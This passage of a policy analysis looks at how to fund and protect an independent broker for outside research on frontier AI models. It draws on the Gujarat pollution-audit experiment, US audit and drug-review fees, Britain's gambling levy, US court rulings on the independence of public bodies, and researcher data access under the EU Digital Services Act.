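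| Basis of the charge | Cloud company | AI specialist | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $90 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| AI revenue | $40 million | $56 million | $4 million |
| Training computation | $50 million | $45 million | $5 million |
| Flat fee | $33 million | $33 million | $33 million |

A levy on revenue would use figures that auditors already check. But a company can hide AI revenue inside the price of an office software package, and a laboratory that gives away a powerful model might pay nothing. A levy on computation would be closer to the activity that worries people, but only the developer knows how much it used. Such a levy would also penalise experiments that never become products, and a developer that trains efficiently could build a dangerous model and pay little.

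A flat fee is simple, and only its size is open to dispute. But it would cost the small laboratory 1.7% of its revenue and the cloud company less than 0.2%, a disparity that would help large developers keep out new competitors. Revenue seems the best basis of the four, with an exemption for small companies and a minimum payment for any developer whose model crosses a capability threshold.

A percentage levy also makes a broker's income rise and fall with AI spending. If that spending fell by 40%, the fund would lose 40% of its income, just as if its largest payer had left. A legislature could avoid this by fixing the total and dividing it among developers by revenue. If one company's revenue fell, the others would pay more and the broker's income would stay the same.

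### A test of central payment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for paying assessors from a common pool comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms, which the plants hired and paid. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

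Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, picked at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
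3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the researchers sent their own teams to these plants, 59% of the teams' readings were over the limit. The auditors had reported most plants as just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut these by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

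Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. Because the same firms behaved differently depending on who chose and paid them, the improvement came mainly from changed incentives.

Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average reduction depends on a few extreme readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if these are capped. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine and kept them.

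The experiment tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business. If the fee was too low, an honest auditor would lose money. There is some separate evidence for the bonuses, because reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the bonuses began. An AI fund that copied only the central payment should not expect an 80% improvement.

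The old system already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were routine. If a plant chooses each new auditor, rotation just gives more firms a reason to be lenient. Rotation should work better in Koivula and Tlaie's plan, where the fund would choose the replacement.

The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test how plants would respond to a levy. Gujarat came closer in 2015, when it began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state and made plants pay a fixed price. But the regulator left out the on-site back-checks, which could expose bad auditors. These were still missing in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), and officials checked the auditors' reports from their desks instead. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests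 that the regulator may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have influenced the decision.

India's national Environment Audit Rules now require a random method for assigning auditors to projects, according to the text that TaxTMI reproduces. The rules took effect on August 29, 2025, as reported in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled payment, rotation and strong penalties for false reports.

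### Differences between factories and AI models

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms audited the plants, and most could measure smoke or waste water equally well. Far fewer organisations can study the internals of a frontier model, and they specialise, so a random draw might assign a group that tests models' hacking skills to judge a model's effect on children. A fund could instead draw at random from a short list of groups qualified for each subject. It could also keep the same team for more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for auditors who need time to learn a client's books.

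Back-checks would also be harder. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but it can repeat an AI test only if the developer keeps that version of the model available and shares the evidence. A contract could require developers to preserve each assessed model for a year and give a second team the same access as the first.

Gujarat's regulator also punished plants, cutting off the electricity or water of about 10% of them at least once in the year before the study. It reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and these plants cleaned up the most. So a truthful report on an AI model may change little if nobody can act on it.

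Random assignment makes no sense for open-ended research, because a project's value lies in a particular scientist's idea, but central payment still makes sense. If a broker pays every approved project from one pool and hides the payers' identities from reviewers, a developer can't easily reward a scientist for favorable results. The broker could also pay a second team to repeat a random share of the published experiments.

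### Four existing charges

Other industries have paid for outside scrutiny for decades. Of the four arrangements below, two fund assessment (of audits and of new medicines) and two fund research.

| Arrangement | Who sets the charge | Who spends the money | Capture or political exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit oversight board | The board proposes a budget and fee; the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them | The board | Leaked inspection plans; an attempt at abolition in 2025; budget cuts in 2026 |
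| US drug-review fees | The regulator negotiates with industry every five years; Congress passes the law | The Food and Drug Administration | Review deadlines agreed with the payers; early limits on safety spending |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers agree to pay about half each | The institute, through independent scientific committees | Findings that industry disliked; either payer can stop |
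| Britain's gambling levy | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Health bodies and a public research funder | Too new for firm evidence; different rates give businesses reasons to lobby |

### The audit oversight board

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. This non-profit corporation inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints its members and approves its rules, standards and budget. *Financial Assurance* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, calls the wider system of financial auditing relatively effective. It also reports suggestions that similar boards train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on their conflicts of interest.

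Public companies and stockbrokers fund the PCAOB through an "accounting support fee". The fee comes from section 109 of the 2002 law, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The board divides the companies' share among them by market value. Audit firms pay only small registration and annual fees, so a firm that does badly in an inspection can't threaten the board's income. An AI equivalent would charge businesses that buy AI services, although a research broker would still need to study the sellers.

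The law left part of Andersen's conflict in place, because each public company still hires and pays its own auditor. Congress restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit and made lead partners rotate every five years. It did not require companies to change audit firms, although three former SEC chairmen had supported the idea.

Senators Warren and Whitehouse complained in a letter that PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in one year. The figure shows that the board was willing to report bad work, but it also suggests that two decades of inspection had not made audits reliable.

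In the clearest case of industry influence, KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG then revised some of its past work before the inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. The support fee protects the board's budget, so it could not have stopped KPMG from gaining influence by offering jobs to the board's staff.

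Politicians have been a bigger threat to the board than those who fund it. In June 2021, SEC leaders removed the chairman and began replacing the other members. Senators Warren and Sanders had asked for this because they thought the board had cut back enforcement and weakened the rules on auditors' independence. People may disagree about whether such a purge cures capture or is an example of it.

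In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB. A House committee approved a text that would have moved its work to the SEC. The Senate version would also have barred the SEC from spending money on that work, leaving nobody to oversee the auditors, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5* (2025). Radical Compliance's *DC Dithers Over PCAOB, State AI Laws* (2025) reported that the attempt failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill and would need 60 votes. The board's compulsory fee did not protect it, because politicians can repeal the charges they impose.

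*SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the board's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million and its support fee by 18.4% to $306 million. The law firm King & Spalding quoted the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that the fee "functions as a tax". Atkins had voted against the board's budget in 2007 because of its members' pay, and this time he had the authority to change it. The chair's pay fell by 52% to about $323,000, which implies an earlier salary of more than $670,000, high enough that cutting it is not evidence of capture.

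Other changes in 2026 affected the board's work more directly. In June the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it set its 2027 budget at $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about 12% less than in 2025. These decisions suit audit firms, but they also fit Atkins's general preference for lighter regulation, so they don't prove that the firms brought them about.

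Automatic federal spending cuts apply to the PCAOB even though it receives no appropriation. Ho reports that $20.6 million of its 2026 budget was withheld as a result. A levy on AI developers meant to protect a broker from federal budget politics would need an explicit exemption from such cuts.

### Drug-review fees

American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since 1992. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and fees cover most of the FDA's spending on regulating human drugs. The FDA spends the money and decides whether to approve each drug. A company pays even if its application fails, so the fee does not buy approval.

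The companies have more influence over the terms. The fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with industry over the fees and the targets it must meet in return, including how quickly it reviews applications. It also consults patients and publishes minutes of its meetings with industry. Congress can change the result, but the FDA has a strong reason to reach an agreement because it would have to lay off many reviewers if the law lapsed.

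The fees were introduced to speed up drug reviews, and faster reviews have helped patients. But in the first decade, the law did not let the FDA spend the fees on monitoring medicines after approval, so its review work grew faster than its safety work. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA researchers disputed the analysis. Even if Carpenter was right, the deadlines were at fault, and a fee without them might not have had the same effect.

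An AI broker could face the same problem if developers agreed to pay a levy in return for a promise that every study would finish within 60 days. That deadline would exclude projects that need several months, such as the imagined university team's. A statute should therefore set the levy without tying it to service targets that developers negotiate.

### Carmakers and the Health Effects Institute

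The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides about half of its core funding, and car and engine makers provide the rest. The companies pay voluntarily, so their contributions aren't a levy. The institute is the closest of the four to a research broker, because it pays outside scientists and publishes their results.

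The institute separates its scientific decisions from both payers. One committee of independent scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results, and the institute publishes the committee's commentary alongside the scientists' report. The payers can suggest subjects but don't choose the researchers or approve the findings. A broker could easily copy this division, which would stop the people who backed a project from judging whether it succeeded.

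Its best-known work also involved brokering access. In the 1990s, two large American studies found that people in cities with more fine-particle pollution died earlier. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the data, which contained confidential details about the participants. The institute arranged for an independent team to examine the data without making them public. In 2000, that team largely confirmed the original results, which supported the pollution limits that many companies had opposed.

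That outcome is good evidence against capture by the carmakers. It may have depended on a balance between two funders that distrusted each other, since the EPA and the companies each needed an answer the other would accept. An AI broker funded by developers and a government could have a similar balance, but only if the two wanted different things. If both wanted American models to sell abroad, neither would restrain the other.

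The arrangement is still vulnerable because the EPA's half of the funding depends on appropriations and the companies can leave. If either side stopped paying, the institute would lose that money and the balance between funders that made its findings credible.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain used to rely on voluntary donations from gambling companies to pay for research, prevention and treatment, and the companies decided how much to give. Much of the money went through a charity called GambleAware. Some researchers refused the money because they thought it would compromise their independence.

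A compulsory levy replaced this system in April 2025. Gambling businesses pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, with the highest rate for most online gambling. Ministers set the rates in regulations that Parliament approved, and the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money.

Half of the levy pays for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, which would give research about £20 million. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that includes the ESRC, runs the research programme, so gambling companies have no say over which scientists it funds. The fixed share is useful because an official with a single budget might keep cutting research, since treatment will always seem more urgent.

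It is too soon to know whether the levy has changed what researchers study or find. Betting shops and casinos pay lower rates than online companies, partly because they have higher running costs, so each part of the industry has a reason to argue for a lower rate. The government also controls how the money is divided and could reduce the research share without changing what companies pay. Under the levy, research doesn't depend on the companies' generosity, but a ministry that wants tax revenue from gambling still influences the budget.

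GambleAware announced in 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026 because the new system would take over its work. A broker that moves from donations to a levy should expect a similar gap, in which donors stop giving before the levy money arrives. Its existing projects would need guaranteed funding during that gap.

### Influence under a compulsory charge

A developer that must pay a levy can still try to reduce it. Its lobbyists rarely need to defeat the levy outright if they can narrow the definition of "frontier model" or move spending into an exempt category. Annual budget approval makes this easier because the broker has to defend its budget every year. A rate set in law, adjusted automatically for inflation and reviewed every five or six years, would give lobbyists fewer opportunities. The reviewers should not include anyone who pays the levy.

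Developers could also gain influence through appointments to the broker's board. The 2002 law allows only two of the PCAOB's five members to be or have been certified public accountants, to keep the profession from running its own regulator. Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* argues that this leaves the board short of recent audit experience. The criticism has some merit, since an AI broker with no former developers on its board might approve experiments that could never work. But limiting their number seems better than having no limit, because the broker can hire technical advisers without giving them votes. Several bodies should share the appointments, and terms should end in different years, because the SEC's power to appoint and remove the PCAOB's whole board let it change the board's direction in 2021.

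A levy also secures funding but not access to models. A developer that resents a finding could keep paying the levy while giving the next research team an older model, a slower connection or a longer security check.

The PCAOB faced a similar problem abroad. It had the legal authority to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the US, but for more than a decade China refused to give its inspectors full access, and the support fee did not help. China gave way in 2022, after Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for several years in a row. An AI levy would need a comparable penalty for withholding access, such as losing government contracts, that would harm the developer more than an embarrassing study would.

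## Public funding across changes of government

A broker could also be funded by taxes and ask developers only for access. It would then have to survive elections, because each new government controls the next budget and can change a public body's purpose. After the United States changed government in January 2025, a small AI testing institute and a research computing programme both survived, with different results. Two organisations that Congress had designed to resist political pressure did much worse.

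### The AI Safety Institute under three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute's first director arrived in February 2024 and its initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute tested models and wrote guidance, so it was closer to an assessor than a broker, but like a broker it depended on developers' cooperation.

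No act of Congress created the institute, so the next administration could change it without legislation. On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

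NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties. The center is industry's main point of contact in the government, and it tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also works to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A university team whose results could embarrass an American developer would therefore have reason to want a different broker, even if the center tests models well.

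The budget has barely changed. Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, about an eighth of what the center's British counterpart gets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated that a much stronger version of the center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

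The center's leadership has been less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The center still had no permanent head in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the AP story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

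The same report said the center had stopped publishing its research. The center has still released some work that is unlikely to embarrass American developers. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the center a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. The bill would make it harder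 for a commerce secretary to abolish the center, but a later Congress could cut its funding until it had almost no staff.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource has had an easier time. NSF launched it as a pilot in 2024 to give academics computing power, data and models, partly through arrangements with technology companies. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* reports that it had supplied more than 400 research teams when NSF announced plans to spend $35 million a year, for up to five years, on a permanent operations center. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that NSF launched the center in September 2026. The House committee also voted 29–0 to put the program into law.

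Trump supported the programme although it began under his predecessor. This is probably partly because it gives universities something they want and doesn't judge any company's product. A broker that arranged critical studies of frontier models couldn't count on the same support.

The programme still depends on NSF's budget. For the 2026 financial year, the White House asked Congress to cut that budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress provided about $8.75 billion. The operations center would take only 0.4% of that, so NSF could protect it even in a bad year if its leaders wished to. But they answer to the president, and NSF has tried to take the atmospheric research center's supercomputer away from its operator.

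### Public broadcasting and money paid two years ahead

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 as a private non-profit that passed federal money to local radio and television stations. By law it was not a government agency, and no more than five of its nine directors could belong to one party. From the 1970s Congress also approved its funding two years in advance, so a politician who disliked a programme could threaten later budgets but not, in theory, the current one.

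The administration began with the board, telling three of the five sitting directors in April 2025 that they were dismissed. The corporation sued, and in June a federal judge declined to block the dismissals while the case continued.

On June 3 the White House asked Congress to cancel $1.07 billion, the corporation's full funding for the 2026 and 2027 financial years. Most spending bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but under a 1974 budget law a simple majority can approve a cancellation that the president requests. The Senate voted 51–48 and the House 216–213, and Trump signed the law on July 24. The first cancelled year was due to start on October 1, so the corporation had about ten weeks' notice instead of the two years that advance funding was meant to provide. It soon announced that it would close, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

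A court could not restore this money because Congress had cancelled it by law. Advance funding protects a body from delay and from a president acting alone, but it offers little protection from a president whose party controls both chambers, because Congress can easily cancel money it has approved but not yet paid out.

### The peace institute and its board

The US Institute of Peace had stronger protection for its board. Congress created it in 1984 as an "independent nonprofit corporation", and its staff are not federal employees for most purposes. The president appoints its directors with the Senate's consent. Under the founding law, a president could remove a director only for reasons such as serious misconduct, or when fellow directors or congressional committees recommended it.

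In February 2025 Trump ordered the institute to shrink to the minimum the law required. On March 14 he dismissed its appointed directors without citing any of the permitted reasons, which left three members who held seats because of their government jobs. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, those three replaced the institute's president and transferred its headquarters to the government's property agency. Their reserved seats had presumably seemed harmless while other directors outnumbered them.

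Beryl Howell, the district judge who heard the institute's lawsuit, found the institute difficult to classify. In March she refused an emergency order, noting that the institute was legally a non-profit but also gave out public money, reported to Congress and had cabinet members on its board. In May, after fuller argument, she ruled that it was outside the executive branch and that the takeover was void. The appeals court suspended her ruling on June 27. It thought the government would probably win because the institute "exercises substantial executive power" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings*, 2025).

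The appeals court then paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*. In November 2025 it refused a request from the dismissed directors' side to protect the institute's assets by restoring part of Howell's ruling. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* still listed the case as open in July 2026. The government had kept the building, although the only court that had fully decided the case had ruled for the directors.

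### What *Slaughter* changed

In March 2025, Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including Rebecca Slaughter. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance", and Trump cited none of these. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, had upheld that rule, and Congress had relied on that decision when it designed dozens of other boards.

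The Supreme Court overruled the precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The majority considered the FTC to be exercising executive power when it writes binding rules, enforces them against companies and sues in federal court.

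The decision still allows Congress to create an independent body that exercises no executive power, such as one that gathers information to help Congress legislate. Roberts also noted that Congress has chartered private organisations such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University without making them part of the government. On the same day, the justices upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI body would lack.

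A broker's independence from the president could depend on whether it can give orders to developers. A broker that reviews proposals, pays for experiments and publishes results might qualify as a body without executive power. The power to order a developer to open a model, and fine it for refusing, would solve the broker's access problem, but the broker would then be enforcing the law against a private company, and the president could remove its board members at will.

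Congress could have a government department require developers to provide access and a private non-profit choose the projects. A hostile president could still tell the department to stop enforcing the requirement, but could not pick the researchers. Even this arrangement carries some legal risk, because the appeals court thought the peace institute exercised executive power even though it could not regulate anyone. That ruling was preliminary, came before *Slaughter*, and concerned a body that works in foreign affairs, where presidents have wide authority. In November 2026, the same court was considering dismissals from two other small boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

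Some protections have survived. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that officials had illegally fired Michael Abramowitz, the director of the government-funded broadcaster Voice of America, because an independent, bipartisan board had not approved the dismissal. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had supported the broadcaster's side in related lawsuits, welcomed the decision in *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). The ruling came more than a year after the firing, so a broker with a similar rule would still need enough money and staff to last through a long case.

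The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other rules Congress could use, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority for a board to act. If the peace institute's board had needed eight directors present, three officials could not have given away its building. However, a president could prevent such a board from acting by leaving seats empty.

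Founding a powerful agency and hoping that presidents respect its independence now looks dangerous. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome in *Slaughter*, wrote that "the President can effectively exercise all those powers too". The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), which criticises the decision, quotes this passage.

### Six ways to protect a public broker

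| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | An official closing or renaming the broker | Congress provides no money, or the president replaces the board |
| Multi-year money | A sudden cut after an unwelcome finding | A simple majority cancels what the government has not yet paid |
| Trust fund with its own revenue | A budget fight every year | Congress repeals the revenue or lets it expire |
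| Endowment | Dependence on later budgets | Markets fall, or someone takes over the board that holds the money |
| Several payers | Closure when one government withdraws | Payers cut spending at the same time |
| Host outside government | Direct orders and dismissals | The government threatens the host's other grants |

The Federation of American Scientists recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own line in the budget for the expanded AI center. Although the broadcasting case does not show it, multi-year money is harder for an administration to withhold until it expires. In August 2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that much of it would expire before Congress had to respond, and the Supreme Court let the administration withhold the money in the meantime. That tactic works only on money that is about to expire.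 Paying a non-profit broker its full five-year award at the start would be safer still, although Congress rarely gives up control so early.

A trust fund goes further by funding the broker outside the annual budget. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which compares medical treatments to find which work best for patients, has had one since 2010. Health insurers and employers that insure their own staff pay into it a few dollars a year for each person they cover, and the Treasury adds amounts that Congress set in law years in advance. PCORI is a non-profit outside the government, and the head of Congress's audit office, not the president, appoints most of its board.

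Under this arrangement, PCORI keeps its income for the whole funding period unless its opponents pass a law to end it, whereas a body with an annual appropriation needs its supporters to pass a budget every year to stay open. Congress renewed PCORI's funding in 2019 for only ten years, so its supporters will need another law in 2029. Opponents could also try to repeal the insurers' charge through a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

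Congress influenced PCORI's research when it wrote the founding law. It barred the institute from using a fixed price for a year of healthy life to judge which treatments are worthwhile. It also reserved three board seats for makers of drugs, medical devices and diagnostic tests, whose products the research compares. Creating a trust fund for an AI broker would probably involve similar bargaining, with developers asking for board seats in return for accepting a levy.

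An endowment would remove even the need for a renewal vote. The broker would invest a large sum and spend only a small share each year. Spending 4% a year is cautious if investments grow about 4% faster than prices over the long run. At that rate, the broker would need $500 million to spend $20 million a year, the amount in the House bill. That is fifty times what the American center now gets in a year, and more than three times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. Spending $155 million a year, the upper estimate for the expanded center, would require an endowment of almost $3.9 billion.

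Markets would also affect the broker's work. If investments fell by 30%, the $500 million fund would drop to $350 million, and a 4% draw would yield $14 million instead of $20 million. Continuing to spend $20 million would take 5.7% a year and might permanently shrink the fund.

Governments occasionally endow research bodies. Britain set up Nesta in 1998 with National Lottery money to support innovation, and made it an independent charity in 2012. Its independence matters because the safety of an endowment depends on who controls the board. If the US government had put $500 million into a body like the peace institute, the three remaining officials might have gained control of the investments as well as the building.

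Funding from several governments would be a cheaper way to spread the risk. If a broker got a third of its money from each of three governments, it could lose some funding after an election in one of them and still keep its staff. But British or Canadian funding would not secure access to American models, as the UK's institute has found.

A university or non-profit host could employ the staff and hold the contracts, so that a minister couldn't simply rename the broker or dismiss its director. The government would still have influence if it paid for the host's other work. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of research grants to Harvard during a dispute over how the university was run. A small non-profit with no other federal grants would be harder to threaten in this way, though it would have fewer lawyers to contest any threat.

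Some supporters of the American center want Congress to authorise a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that would raise private money for NIST's work. The foundation could keep a broker running through a year of low public funding. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that the foundation could pay for large-scale technical work over the long term. The private donors might also include developers or their investors.

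### Independence and democratic control

One objection to this protection is that voters may have good reasons to change a public body. Suppose an endowed broker's trustees choose their own successors and care mainly about AI escaping human control. They could reject studies of fraud or harm to children for decades, and no election would affect them. The majority in *Slaughter* argued more generally that voters can't punish anyone for a bad decision if they can't tell who is responsible for it. Roberts also quoted an article that Elena Kagan, who dissented in the case, wrote before she became a justice. In it, she argued that protecting officials from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them.

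In 2025, Congress voted openly to end funding for public broadcasting, and voters who objected knew whom to blame. At the peace institute that same year, the administration acted without asking Congress to change the law or redirect the money, according to Howell's opinion as reproduced by FindLaw. A broker should have to accept a decision like the one Congress made, however harmful its staff think it is. Protecting the broker from actions like the administration's would still leave it under democratic control, because Congress wrote the rules that the administration ignored.

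A founding law could let elected politicians set the broker's broad purpose and total budget at fixed intervals, but give them no say over individual projects or findings. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a five-year authorisation for the expanded center, with a review by Congress's auditors after three years and a separate study of its scientific quality by the National Academies. Such reviews could show whether trustees had narrowed the research, and would not depend on the president's opinion of the latest results.

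Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that independence from governments matters as well as independence from companies. She would accept government-funded computing if there were safeguards. In a survey by the coalition, 85% of respondents named lack of funding as a top barrier to their work, so many researchers would probably find it hard to refuse public money or reject a funder's conditions.

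## One broker or several: data access under the EU Digital Services Act

Public money does not give a broker any right to a company's data or models. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), however, a national regulator can order a large online service to share internal data with researchers the regulator has vetted. The duty applies to services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to the services covered (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Outside researchers therefore have an enforceable claim on some of a frontier developer's data. But one regulator, in Ireland, decides most applications, and a single decision-maker can narrow research even when researchers have a legal right to data.

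### From application to data

Researchers apply directly to the platform for public posts and similar material. For internal data, they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each member state appoints to enforce the Act. Internal data can include what individual users saw, how the platform moderated content, and test results for new features. The Act and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set the procedure and deadlines.

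| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Asking for changes to the order | Platform | 15 days |
| Ruling on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Asking for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agreeing on a mediator | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Both | 40 working days |

A contested request that uses all of this time takes about 33 weeks, not counting extensions or lawsuits.

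Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project and can keep the data secure. They must disclose their funding, promise to publish their results free of charge, and explain why they need these particular data for this period. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. The researchers can work anywhere in the world, as the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, points out.

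If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is in effect an order. The request sets the dates and terms of access, such as whether researchers receive a copy of the data or work on a secure server. The platform can suggest terms but does not decide them. It also can't hinder the research by restricting standard analytical tools or making researchers delete data, unless the request says so. In Social Science One, Facebook's lawyers made the final decisions on questions like these.

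A platform can ask for changes only by claiming that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative. Commercial concerns may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. If the platform disagrees with the coordinator's ruling, it can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and the ruling stands if mediation fails. Either side can also go to court.

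Rejected researchers have fewer options. The coordinator must tell them why it rejected them, but the regulation gives them no right to mediation. They can join a platform's mediation only if the coordinator invites them.

### When the researcher and the platform are in different countries

The coordinator in the platform's country decides on each application. Researchers in the EU may apply through their own country's coordinator, which forwards the application with an advisory initial assessment. Most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the decision usually belongs to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin too. Coimisiún na Meán expects so many applications that its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages European researchers to apply through their own country's coordinator first.

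In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application for data access. The team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study whether paid political content on TikTok had unfairly helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened, and assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply. On February 19, 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application under Irish law for failing five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in English or Irish.

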